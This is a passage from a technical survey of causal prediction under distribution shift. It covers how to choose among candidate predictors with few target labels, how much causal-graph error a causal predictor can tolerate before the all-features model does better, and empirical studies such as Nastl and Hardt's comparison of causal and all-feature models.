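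Exponential weights achieve this faster rate on average over samples, but not always with high probability. The STAR estimator achieves it with high probability for bounded data. It finds the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples, considers all mixtures of that candidate with one other, and picks the mixture with the lowest error.

### What too few labels cannot do

Kostin and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using two candidates and unlimited source data. Patients belong to two equally large groups, and Y is +1 or −1. In the source domain, Y averages 0.1 in both groups. The first candidate predicts 0.1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, and the second does the reverse. In the target domain, Y still averages 0.1 in one group but averages 0 in the other. One candidate is exactly right, and the other has an excess risk of 0.01, which is also the margin.

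The source data are the same whichever group changed, so the analyst can learn which one did only from target labels. Distinguishing an average of 0.1 from an average of 0 takes about 1/margin labels, which is 100 here. With ten labels, every method has at least a 3/8 chance, in at least one of the two cases, of an excess risk of at least an eighth of the margin. A method that must pick one of the candidates does worse. When the margin is below 1/(16n), where n is the number of target labels, it can pick the wrong candidate at least 7/16 of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

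The upper and lower bounds therefore both scale as 1/margin for two candidates, if the better one is close to the best rule. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the factor log K is necessary for larger collections. When the margin is narrow, choosing the wrong candidate does little harm, because it increases the error only by the margin.

### The four-feature example with 4 and 8 labels

Suppose the analyst knows the graph and the shift set but not the size of the shift. The two candidates are the all-feature model, whose excess risk is t²/9, and the model using X1, X2 and X4, whose excess risk is 1/6. The table assumes Gaussian noise and unlimited source data, and shows what happens if the analyst picks the candidate with the lower error on the labelled target examples. The expected loss is the margin times the probability of a wrong choice.

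| Shift t | Margin | Labels for a 95% chance of the right choice | Expected loss, 4 labels | Expected loss, 8 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | about 370 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.28 | about 30 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.83 | about 7 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.61 | about 3 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |

At t = 1, the analyst would need far more than 1/margin = 18 labels because neither candidate is close to the best rule, but the wrong choice hardly matters. At t = 4, the wrong choice would matter a great deal, but a few labels are enough to avoid it. The expected loss is highest between these two values of t.

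Kostin and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran their algorithm on this example, with uniform noise, 1,000 source observations and 3,000 repetitions. They compared three collections: the two candidates above, the eight sets that contain X1, and all 16 subsets. The median risks were:

- **Small shifts:** All three collections gave nearly the same risk as the all-feature model, with either 4 or 8 labels.
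- **Medium shifts:** With 4 labels, the algorithm did worse than the model with X1, X2 and X4, and larger collections generally made this worse. With 8 labels, all three collections came closer to that model.
- **Large shifts:** All three collections reached that model's risk of 0.50, even with 4 labels.

Causal knowledge was therefore most useful for medium shifts. Large shifts made the unstable models so inaccurate that the labels alone were enough to eliminate them.

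The eight sets are those that pass invariance tests when the source domains differ only in X1. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) reduces them to X1 alone, but the eight sets are much more useful with target labels. On the order of 1/t² labels are enough to eliminate the unstable sets, leaving {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4}. A large shift doesn't make it easier to choose between these two, because the margin between them is always 0.5.

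### Experiments on real data

Kostin and colleagues tested the algorithm on two datasets from the light tunnel (the device with light sensors described earlier) and one gene expression dataset. They added the target-only model to the candidates if any candidate passed step 1.

In the first light tunnel experiment, they predicted one sensor's reading from other variables. They had 10,000 observations from each of three source domains. The target domain had a strong shift that was absent from all three. The candidates were the feature sets that ICP accepted. Over 50 runs, the pooled source model had the highest mean absolute error, followed by anchor regression and a model on the intersection of the accepted sets. The algorithm had a low error with few labels, but its advantage over picking the candidate with the lowest error appeared at larger sample sizes.

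The second experiment predicted the brightness of the light source from photographs. The features were 512 numbers per image from CLIP, a pretrained image network. Kostin and colleagues trained a linear model for each of the seven combinations of three source domains and each of three objectives, which gave 21 candidates. All three objectives gave similar models with high errors when trained on all the source domains. In five runs, only their algorithm moved from the error of the best candidate to that of the target-only model as labels accumulated. Picking the candidate with the lowest error led to negative transfer. The candidates were not causal feature sets, so this result supports the aggregation method more than it supports the use of causal knowledge.

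The gene expression experiment used the ten most active genes in a line of human cells. One randomly chosen gene was the target variable. The source data came from unaltered cells and from cells with one of three other genes suppressed, and the target domain was the suppression experiment that differed most from the unaltered cells. ICP had accepted no feature set, probably because many unmeasured genes act as hidden causes, so the candidates were the 512 subset models mentioned earlier. The number of labels ranged from 5 to 60. Each of the 20 runs had only 62 test cells, and again the collection contained no causal knowledge.

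In all three experiments, Kostin and colleagues used a different algorithm from the one in the theorem. They used exponential weights and set both constants to an upper estimate of the residual variance. They acknowledge that this choice may not satisfy the theorem's conditions but say it performed best in practice.

### When no feature set is good enough

Restricting the candidates to feature sets can exclude a good predictor. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which Y is the last digit of X1 − X2 plus noise in the source domain and of X3 − X2 plus noise in the target domain. The direct causes differ, so the regression of Y on its causes in one domain fails in the other. But the mechanism is still a noisy subtraction, and a model that learned it from X1 and X2 works in the target domain if given X3 in place of X1.

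An analyst who doesn't know which variables correspond across domains can try every ordered selection of features in each domain, fitting predictors to target data alone or to target and source data together. With three features, this gives at most 98 predictors. The analyst then chooses among them using held-out target labels. The error added by this choice shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels.

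If every source model needs correction, for example because Y's mechanism has changed, Kostin and colleagues' algorithm should fall back on the target-only model. This avoids serious negative transfer but gains nothing from the source data. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, instead adjust the source model in a few directions. For linear models in which Y causes the features, they prove that the number of labels needed depends on how many directions the shift affects, not on the total number of features. If the type of shift is unknown, their algorithm adjusts several starting models and uses a small validation set to choose among the results. The penalty for having to choose grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting models.

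### Limits of the guarantee

Kostin and colleagues' theorem covers linear models with bounded features and outcomes. Known results on aggregation would extend it to noise with moderately heavy tails, though with an extra factor of log n. The candidate collection must also contain a good model, and their method for building the collection can fail if the analyst infers the wrong graph because of hidden causes or a wrong model form.

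The theorem also requires a minimum number of labels. This minimum grows at least in proportion to d log(d/α), and it also depends on the largest possible size of the feature vector and on how strongly the features are correlated. For the four-feature example with α = 5%, the formula gives more than 1,000 labels before multiplying by a constant that the paper leaves unspecified, so the simulations with 4 and 8 labels are far outside the guarantee. The theorem shows how the required number of labels depends on the margins and the size of the collection, but it is not useful for deciding how many patients to label.

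The labelled patients must also be a random sample from the domain where the hospital will use the model. If doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients who are ill enough for a biopsy, the algorithm will choose the best predictor for those patients, which may be the wrong one for everyone else.

### What unlabelled target data can settle

Hospitals usually have far more patients with known features than with confirmed diagnoses. The algorithm's distances depend only on the features, so data from unlabelled patients could make the distances more accurate. The hospital can also use these patients to check whether two candidates give nearly the same predictions, in which case the choice between them doesn't matter.

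The causal direction determines whether unlabelled data can also show how to adapt a model. Ha and Chen point out that when the features cause Y, unlabelled data reveal only the features' new distribution, not how Y responds to them. When Y causes the features, a change in how Y affects them can alter their distribution. A common method is to find a combination of features that has the same distribution in both domains and train the predictor on it. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (2020) shows that, in linear models, this gives a low target error if Y causes the features and Y's distribution stays the same. If Y's distribution changes, or if any of the features cause Y, the method does no better than the source model.

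For example, suppose a disease score Y has mean 0 and variance 1 in the source domain, and two instruments each measure it with independent noise of variance 1. The best predictor is a third of the sum of the two readings. In the target domain, both readings are higher by 3 on average. Either both instruments have a new offset, or the patients are more ill. The hospital can subtract 3 from each reading to match the source data, or it can leave the readings alone:

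| True cause of the higher readings | Risk after subtracting 3 | Risk without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Both instruments have a new offset | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Patients are more ill | 9.33 | 1.33 |

If the variables are Gaussian, the readings have the same distribution in both cases, so the hospital cannot tell from unlabelled data which correction is right, even after choosing one. With one labelled patient, it could check whether the corrected prediction is off by about 3, which would identify the right correction more than 99% of the time.

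## Calculating how much graph error a causal predictor can tolerate

Without labels from the target domain, an analyst has to decide in advance whether the causal graph is reliable enough to use, or whether to use the all-feature model, which needs no graph. The *tolerance* of a causal predictor is the largest graph error, or the largest probability of a given error, at which it still has lower risk in the target domain than the all-feature model.

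For a linear model whose variables shift by constant amounts, the analyst can calculate the tolerance exactly. The risk of any fixed predictor is then

target risk = source risk + kt²,

where t is the size of the shift and k is the square of the distance that the predictor's error moves when t = 1. With enough source data, the all-feature model has the lowest source risk, so a causal predictor can only win through a smaller k. If its source risk is R, and the all-feature model has R_all and k_all, it wins when

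t² > (R − R_all)/(k_all − k).

If k is as large as k_all or larger, it does not win at any t.

### Single mistakes in the four-feature example

In the four-feature example, X1 and X2 cause Y, X3 and X4 are its effects, and the equations for X1, X2 and X3 shift by t. The all-feature model gives X3 a weight of 1/3, so its error moves by t/3 and its risk is 1/3 + t²/9. The table compares this with the correct parents and with sets that result from one wrong arrow:

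| Features used | Mistake | Target risk | Beats all features when |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | None | 1 | t > 2.45 |
| X1, X2, X4 | Takes the unshifted child for a parent | 1/2 | t > 1.22 |
| X1 | Omits X2, which does not shift | 2 | t > 3.87 |
| X1 | Omits X2, which shifts | 2 + t² | never |
| X1, X2, X3 | Takes the shifted child for a parent | 1/2 + t²/4 | never |

Even a predictor that uses the correct parents outperforms a model built without causal knowledge only when the shift is fairly large, because it gives up the information in X3 and X4. Mistaking X4 for a parent halves the risk, although it is a causal error. An analyst who knows that X4 does not shift would choose the same set on purpose. Mistaking X3 for a parent removes the advantage at every t, because without X4 the predictor gives the unstable X3 a weight of 1/2, which is more than the model built without causal knowledge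 gives it.

Omitting a parent does less damage if the predictor also uses an effect of Y. With X1 and X4, the risk is 2/3 if X2 stays the same, which is lower than the all-feature model's risk for t above 1.73. If X2 shifts, X4 captures most of the change, and the risk is 2/3 + t²/9, only 1/3 above the all-feature model's.

The thresholds also depend on how informative the discarded features are. The next table keeps the correct parents and changes only the noise in the two effects:

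| Noise variance of X3 | Noise variance of X4 | Weight of X3 in the all-feature model | Parents win when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | t > 2.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | t > 5.48 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.44 | t > 1.68 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 | t > 1.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.11 | t > 6.71 |

A more accurate X4 raises the threshold, because the parents-only model loses more accuracy by leaving X4 out and the all-feature model relies less on X3. If X3 is more accurate in training, the threshold falls, because the all-feature model relies more on X3 and loses more accuracy when X3 shifts.

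Mistakes about the shift set change the thresholds too. Suppose an analyst uses X1, X2 and X4, but X4 also shifts by t. The analyst's predictor then has risk 1/2 + t²/4. If X3 and X4 shift in the same direction, the all-feature model's risk rises to 1/3 + 4t²/9, so the analyst's predictor has lower risk for t above 0.93. If they shift in opposite directions, the two errors cancel in the all-feature model, and its risk stays at 1/3, which is lower than the analyst's at every t.

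### Why a count of wrong edges is not enough

The usual measure of graph error, the structural Hamming distance, counts missing, added and reversed edges. Every mistake in the first table has a distance of 1, but the thresholds range from 1.22 to infinity.

Some wrong edges don't affect a predictor built on the parents of Y. For example, a false arrow from X3 to X4 leaves those parents unchanged. But it does affect a predictor built on the stable blanket, which excludes shifted children and everything downstream of them. The false arrow puts X4 downstream of X3, so the analyst drops X4, and the threshold rises from 1.22 to 2.45.

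Weighting types of error differently helps only if the weights suit the problem. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) use a distance that adds 1 for an added arrow, 1/3 for a reversed one and 1/4 for a missing one. They argue that an added arrow can introduce a spurious correlation, while a missing arrow mainly reduces accuracy. But in the four-feature example, a missing arrow can be the worst error. Omitting a shifting parent adds t² to the risk, four times as much as mistaking the shifted child for a parent.

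*Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a measure by Henckel and colleagues that is more suitable for estimating causal effects. It counts how many formulas for causal effects the assumed directed acyclic graph (DAG) gets right. A counterpart for prediction would compare the feature sets that two graphs recommend for the same shift, and then the risks of those sets.

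### From a threshold to a curve

An analyst is usually unsure whether the graph contains a particular error. Suppose that the procedure for finding the parents also includes the shifted child X3 with probability q. The resulting predictor has a lower expected risk than the all-feature model if

(1 − q) × 1 + q(1/2 + t²/4) < 1/3 + t²/9,

which gives

q < (t²/9 − 2/3)/(t²/4 − 1/2)

for t above 2.45. Below that, even the correct parents lose. The same calculation for the other errors gives these limits on q:

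| Shift t | Includes the shifted child | Omits a parent that shifts | Omits a parent that does not shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 3% | 33% |
| 4 | 32% | 7% | no limit |
| 5 | 37% | 8% | no limit |
| 10 | 43% | 10% | no limit |
| Very large | 44% | 11% | no limit |

Larger shifts raise the tolerable probability of graph error, but only up to a point, because they also make the wrong predictor worse. For the shifted child, this probability approaches 4/9 as the shift grows. Deciding whether to include X3 by coin toss would be wrong half the time, so it would do worse on average than the all-feature model, however large the shift.

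Averaging the predictor that uses X1 and X2 with the one that uses X1, X2 and X3 works much better than choosing between them by coin toss. The average has risk 0.625 + 0.0625t² and beats the all-feature model when t is above 2.45, the same threshold as for the predictor that uses the correct parents. At t = 3, its risk is 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the all-feature model and an expected 1.88 for the coin toss.

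Several possible errors share one budget. At t = 3, the correct parents are ahead by 0.33. Including X3 costs 1.75 relative to the correct parents, and omitting a shifting parent costs 10. If the two errors have probabilities q₁ and q₂ and never occur together, the causal predictor wins when

1.75q₁ + 10q₂ < 0.33.

A 2% chance of omitting the parent uses up 0.20 of this, so the chance of including the child can be at most 7.6%. The error rates of searches on small samples can easily exceed such limits. In the hospital example, IAMB missed the disease's only parent more than half the time with 100 patients at the 5% significance level. The analyst can estimate these probabilities from bootstrap frequencies or a graph posterior, but either may be poorly calibrated.

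The size of the shift, t, is also uncertain. Every risk here is linear in t², so the expected risk depends on the shift only through its mean square. Suppose t is 5 in one deployment out of five and 0 in the others, which gives a mean square of 5. The model that uses the correct parents has the lower average risk only when the mean square exceeds 6, so the all-feature model does better here even if the analyst is certain of the graph.

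### A procedure for real data

With real data, the analyst can find the crossovers by simulation:

1. **List the doubtful edges.** These include edges that differ between resamples or algorithms, edges whose direction varies within the equivalence class, and arrows that experts dispute.
2. **Change the edges and refit.** For each change, and for plausible combinations of changes, find the recommended feature set and train a new predictor. Changes that leave the feature set the same need no further work.
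3. **Simulate shifts.** Take one plausible graph as the truth. Add t to a variable that might shift in held-out source data, and pass the change on to everything downstream using equations fitted to that graph. If Y is downstream, its values have to change as well.
4. **Find the crossovers.** Increase t from zero and record where each predictor's risk falls below that of the all-feature model. Then repeat the simulation with the other plausible graphs as the truth.
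5. **Report the crossovers next to real differences.** A crossover at two standard deviations means little by itself, but it is informative if the source hospitals have never differed by more than half a standard deviation.

Take the five-variable hospital example again, with scanners that raise every score by t. The referral priority depends on the score, so it rises by t too. The procedure gives:

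| Features used | Target risk | Beats all features when | Risk at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.29 + 0.61t² | – | 2.73 |
| Smoking (correct) | 0.64 | t > 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Priority, mistaken for the parent | 0.44 + 0.19t² | t > 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Smoking and score, with the score mistaken for a parent | 0.40 + 0.30t² | t > 0.58 | 1.58 |
| None, because the search missed smoking | 1 | t > 1.08 | 1.00 |

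In this example, the causal predictor still beats the all-feature model under each of these mistakes if the shift is large enough, because the all-feature model depends so heavily on the score. Two of the wrong sets start to beat the all-feature model at a smaller shift than the correct parent does, but their risk keeps growing with t. The analyst should therefore report the risks at larger shifts along with the crossovers.

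As before, the direction of the edge between smoking and disease matters only if smoking might shift. If the disease caused smoking, raising smoking by t would leave the disease unchanged. The predictor that uses only smoking would then have risk 0.64 + 0.36t², which is higher at every t than the all-feature model's 0.29 + 0.07t².

The simulation covers only the graphs and kinds of shift the analyst lists. A new scanner could change the slope or noise of the score instead of adding a constant, which would give different crossovers.

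### Bounds over all plausible graphs

When many edges are doubtful, there are too many possible graphs for the analyst to check each one separately. Padh and colleagues developed a way to search the plausible graphs for the smallest and largest values of a causal effect. The user marks each possible edge as certain, forbidden or unknown, and every graph without cycles that fits these labels counts as plausible.

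In their small example, the sure arrows are X1 → X2, X3 → X4 and X4 → X2. The unknown ones are X1 → X3, X1 → X4 and X4 → X1. Of the eight combinations of unknown arrows, three contain a loop, which leaves five graphs. The analyst wants to know how X2 responds when someone sets X3. If the analyst adjusts for the parents of X3, the five graphs give only two different answers, one from a regression that includes X1 and one from a regression without it.

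For larger problems, the method replaces the list of graphs with an optimization:

1. Each unknown arrow gets an adjustable number that determines its probability. The sure and forbidden arrows stay fixed.
2. The program samples a definite graph from these probabilities, finds the variables to adjust for in that graph, and estimates the effect with one regression.
3. A sampled arrow is either present or absent, so the estimate has no useful gradient with respect to it. The program therefore uses the definite graph to calculate the effect, but the underlying probabilities to calculate the gradient. This is the *straight-through Gumbel-Softmax* estimator.
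4. A penalty keeps the graph free of loops. One such penalty uses the fact that powers of the matrix of arrows count the paths between variables, so any path from a variable back to itself makes the penalty positive.
5. The program runs once to minimize the effect and once to maximize it.

A penalty does not always remove every loop, so Padh and colleagues also tried a version that rules out loops by sampling orderings of the variables. They did not enforce the sure arrows in this version, which can make its bounds wider.

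In 5,670 simulations with linear mechanisms, the bounds contained the true effect 97% of the time with the penalty and every time with the sampled orderings. On average, they covered 93% of the true range over all plausible graphs with the penalty and 99% with the sampled orderings, but the bounds were about two and a half times as wide as the part they covered. The time needed to compute them hardly changed as the number of graphs grew by several orders of magnitude, while checking every graph soon became infeasible.

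Padh and colleagues partly attribute the extra width of their bounds to local optima, but their deliberate allowance for sampling error is a more convincing explanation. A search that stops at a local optimum misses the most extreme graphs, which makes the bounds too narrow rather than too wide.

They also applied the method to data on 747 children from a study of home visits to infants with low birth weight, using simulated outcomes. They ran the PC algorithm several times with the variables in different orders, and treated an arrow as certain if it appeared in every run and as forbidden if it appeared in none. The bounds on the average effect were 2.4 and 7.2, and the true value was 4.7. The bounds therefore showed that the effect was positive but left its size uncertain by a factor of three.

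These are bounds on effects, and tolerance concerns a difference between two risks. For linear models with a constant shift in one variable, the two are closely related. If the predictor gives feature X_j the weight c_j, then

k = (effect of the shifted variable on Y − Σ c_j × its effect on X_j)²,

where the effects are total effects, including indirect ones, and the shifted variable's effect on itself is 1. For the all-feature model in the four-feature example, a shift in X3 has no effect on Y, so k = (0 − 1/3)² = 1/9. In the two-variable example, the effect of Z on Y is between 0 and 0.8. For the predictor 0.8Z and a shift of 2, this gives a risk between 0.36 and 2.92, the same two values as before.

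An adapted method would search for the graph that is least favourable to the causal predictor, meaning the one with the largest value of

risk of the causal predictor − risk of the all-feature model.

If this maximum is below zero at some shift size, the causal predictor wins under every plausible graph. The adaptation would need several additions:

- The user has to supply the shift set and the size of the shift, neither of which is part of an effect query.
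- All the effects in the formula for k must come from the same graph. Combining separate bounds is still valid, but it can pair values that no single graph produces, so the result is too pessimistic.
- For nonlinear models, one regression per graph is not enough. The program has to refit the mechanisms of the shifted variables and everything downstream, then simulate the target domain.
- The program should exclude graphs that contradict the data. Padh and colleagues define their collection only by sure and forbidden arrows, so it can include graphs that an independence test would reject.

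Their method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so the adapted version would inherit this limitation.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong graphs

Researchers have also deliberately added errors to correct graphs and measured the effects. None of the experiments below compares a causal predictor with an all-feature model across a range of shifts, so it matters which outcome each one measures.

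In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) measured how well a neural network predicts an outcome after an intervention. They pretrained the network on simulated causal systems and gave it a table of causal relations as an extra input. For each ordered pair of variables, the table contains 1 if the first is a direct or indirect cause of the second, −1 if it is not, and 0 if this is unknown. They then corrupted a growing share of the entries in a correct table, either by replacing them with 0 or by reversing their signs. Reversing entries made predictions worse rapidly, while replacing them with 0 did so only gradually.

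Hiding an entry is safer than reversing it because the model then relies on the data. In a related test on 30,000 simulated datasets, the mean squared error with every entry hidden did not differ significantly from that of a model trained without any causal input. A reversed entry pushes the model toward a wrong answer, which the data may be unable to correct if the variables are linear and Gaussian. Reversing single entries can also create impossible tables in which two variables cause each other, so the experiment may overstate the harm from an expert's ordinary mistake.

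A correct table helped only slightly on average. For squared error, the benefit was close to zero except in roughly the fifth of datasets where intervening changed the outcome's distribution most. This resembles the thresholds above, where even a correct graph does not help until the shift is large enough.

Reuter and colleagues also compared their network with CausalPFN, a pretrained network that always assumes that adjusting for the observed features removes all confounding. On the IHDP benchmark, where this assumption holds, CausalPFN had a relative error of 0.03 for the average effect, compared with 0.49 for their own network with partial causal information. Their network did clearly better on simulated data that violated the assumption. Each test favored one of the networks, because CausalPFN's training data resemble the benchmark and the simulated data came from the simulator that Reuter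 and colleagues used for training. Still, the results fit the idea that committing to a structure can help or hurt accuracy a lot, depending on whether the structure is right.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, measured something further from prediction error. Their method uses a causal graph to score how much each gene contributes to a model's output, and the outcome is how well these scores pick out the genes that drive a simulated cell's development. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8. They then damaged the part of the graph that contains the driving genes:

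| Change | 25% of edges | 50% of edges | 75% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| False edges added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True edges removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True edges reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing a quarter of the edges lowered the score more than removing half of them. The same changes to edges between genes that play no part in development left the score between 96 and 98, even when 75% of those edges were wrong. The type and location of an error therefore mattered much more than the number of errors.

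Michiels and colleagues suggest that false edges do little harm because they carry no real signal, so the fitted model gives them almost no weight. This explanation does not apply to the most dangerous false edge in prediction, which treats a shifted child of Y as a parent. The child strongly predicts Y in the source data, so the predictor gives it a large weight.

De Felice and colleagues measured ordinary classification accuracy, using learned graphs instead of deliberately damaged ones. Their networks predict concepts that people can understand, such as "smoker", and pass this information along a causal graph of the concepts to the target. On data simulated from a car insurance model, the true graph had 52 edges and the learned graph had 18 wrong edges, but accuracy was 66.4% with either graph. This result does not show that the errors would be harmless after a shift, because the training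 and test data came from the same distribution and the network can also pass information from the input to each concept without using the graph.

The researchers did test one shift, using images of colored digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. All the odd digits were green in training, but all the even digits were green in testing. A language model removed an edge that causal discovery had added between color and the answer. Even with this correction, the network failed on the test images, as did all the others, because the part that processes the image had learned to rely on color. Its accuracy rose to about 90% only when the researchers gave it the true digit. A correct graph over the concepts was therefore not enough to make the predictions robust.

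### What a general theorem would need

None of these results guarantees in general that a causal predictor beats the all-feature model as long as the graph error stays below some limit. Padh and colleagues bound causal effects, and Kostin and colleagues prove theorems about how many target labels are needed to choose between candidates.

The four-feature example shows that a useful theorem cannot rely only on the number of wrong edges. One wrong edge can remove the causal predictor's advantage at every shift size, so the limit would have to be zero. A useful theorem would have to restrict which edges can be wrong, how strongly the variables on those edges depend on each other, and which mechanisms shift and by how much. In the linear case, the formula for k combines exactly these quantities, but it gives a tolerance only once the analyst has a plausible range for each.

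## Comparing with a model trained on all features

We can calculate how large a shift must be before a causal predictor outperforms the all-feature model, but only data from real domains can show whether real shifts are that large. Nastl and Hardt compared predictors that use causal features with predictors that use all available features on 16 prediction tasks with natural differences between domains. They found no task where the causal features generalized better.

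### The tasks and the feature groups

Each task is a yes-or-no classification. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data, and two from US surveys on medical spending and household income. Models are trained on some domains and tested on one or more others. For example, the target domain is New England in the income task and patients insured by Medicare in the hospital mortality task.

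| Task | Domains differ in | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | US region | 28 | 25 | 12 | – |
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Public health coverage | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
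| College completion | Type of college | 118 | 34 | 11 | – |
| ASSISTments (online tutor) | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
| Length of intensive care | Insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Hospital mortality | Insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
| Childhood lead | Poverty | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | Time in intensive care | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
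| Use of health care | Insurance | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |
| Poverty | Citizenship | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. A feature is *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. The *arguably causal* features are these plus any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may affect them too. A feature is *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

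For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, heart disease and stroke are among the anti-causal features.

### Training and selection

For each task and feature group, Nastl and Hardt trained 23 types of model, or 12 if the task had only one usable training domain. These included boosted trees, neural networks and methods for domain generalization. They tried 50 settings for each type and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains. With three feature groups, eight tasks with several training domains and eight with only one, they trained 42,000 models. They trained another 468,000 for additional analyses and robustness checks.

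Of the remaining models, they reported those that no other model in the same feature group beat on both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. This last step uses target-domain results, so the best figures are slightly optimistic for every group.

### All features won or tied in every task

The all-feature models had the highest accuracy, or tied for it within error bars, in all 16 tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain. The arguably causal group likewise did at least as well as the causal group in all 16.

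Out-of-domain accuracy ranged from about 60% to 80% in the income task but varied by only about one percentage point in the diabetes task. In the childhood lead task, every group's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve, so we can't use this task to tell which group is better.

In seven tasks, models trained on only the causal features did little more than predict the majority class. Such a model can look stable because it has little accuracy to lose. But accuracy often dropped more between domains for models trained on the causal features than for those trained on all features, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. The causal model's accuracy dropped less only for hospital mortality, where it predicted the majority class. The drops for the arguably causal features and for all features were indistinguishable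 in 15 tasks.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, and the results were unexpected. Models trained on these features alone did no better in-domain than predicting the majority class, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

Methods designed to learn invariant relations did not change the result. Nastl and Hardt ran five of them on the eight tasks with enough training domains. One was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for a representation of the features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. None of the five improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

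### Checks that bear on graph error

Since sorting features by hand can introduce mistakes, Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time. No reduced set beat the full set of features out-of-domain, except in ASSISTments. Adding single features to the arguably causal group gave similar or better accuracy. So no single sorting mistake explains the main result, although several together could.

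They also drew 500 random feature subsets for each of 14 tasks, leaving out the two tasks with 7,491 features. Again, ASSISTments was the only task where a subset did significantly better than the full set. If each feature had an even chance of selection, about half the subsets lacked any given feature. The check would therefore have detected a single feature harmful enough to outweigh the loss of half the others. It could easily miss a gain that requires dropping several particular features and keeping all the rest, because the income task alone has about eight million possible subsets.

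In ASSISTments, the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the result but note that the mix of skills differs significantly between the training schools and the ten test schools. Perhaps the training data contained too few questions on some of the skills that are common in the test schools. Even if the relation between a parent and the target is stable, a model still has to estimate it at the parent's values that occur in the target domain.

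Replacing human judgement with causal discovery did not help either:

| Algorithm | Tasks tried | Tasks with any parents found | Parents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICP (invariant causal prediction) | 6 | 1 | Unemployment: position in household, worked last week |
| PC | 14 | 4 | One to four features each |
| FCI (a version of PC that allows hidden causes) | 14 | 1 | Diabetes: high blood pressure |

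Nastl and Hardt regard high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes, and working last week as an effect of employment status. Score-matching algorithms, another approach to causal discovery, would have needed almost 3 tebibytes of memory for the income task. On a sample of 1,000 people, one of these algorithms identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

In four of the six tasks, ICP rejected every feature set, so it found none with a stable relation to the target even across the training domains. But the income sample had 121,154 people, and with so much data a test can reject invariance because of differences too small to matter for prediction.

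### Were the causal features stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that the study did not test causal theory, because its causal features were not stable. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models: income, public health coverage and voting. Nastl and Hardt had plotted each feature's *concept shift*, or how much the target's relation to the feature changes between domains. Many of the largest shifts were in features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while many of the other features showed little or no shift.

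Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels are wrong or that hidden variables confound the relations. A third explanation is possible. The plots show each feature separately, but the theory implies only that the target's distribution given all its parents together is stable. In the four-feature example, X1 and X2 are both parents of Y. If X2 rises by t, the mean of Y at any value of X1 also rises by t, even though both labels are right and Y's mechanism is unchanged.

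The domains for public health coverage are people with and without disabilities, and three of its eight causal features record difficulties with hearing, vision and thinking. These features can hardly vary among people without a disability, so that domain contains almost no information about their effects.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where causal features win. Their data follow

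y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features and the noise has variance 1. They trained linear regressions with s = 1. The all-feature model predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the causal model predicted better when s changed to −1. If all the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 and the squares of the coefficients in b add up to 1, the risks are easy to calculate:

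| s in the target domain | Causal feature only, 1 + s² | All features, 1 + (1 − s)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The causal model therefore predicts better once the non-causal features have lost more than half their effect, even without a full reversal. However, the equation for y contains r, so r would also be a cause of y in a structural causal model. If s multiplied ax instead, the same calculation would show that dropping x is better. The experiment therefore shows the value of stable features, whatever their causal role.

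### Why the extra features helped

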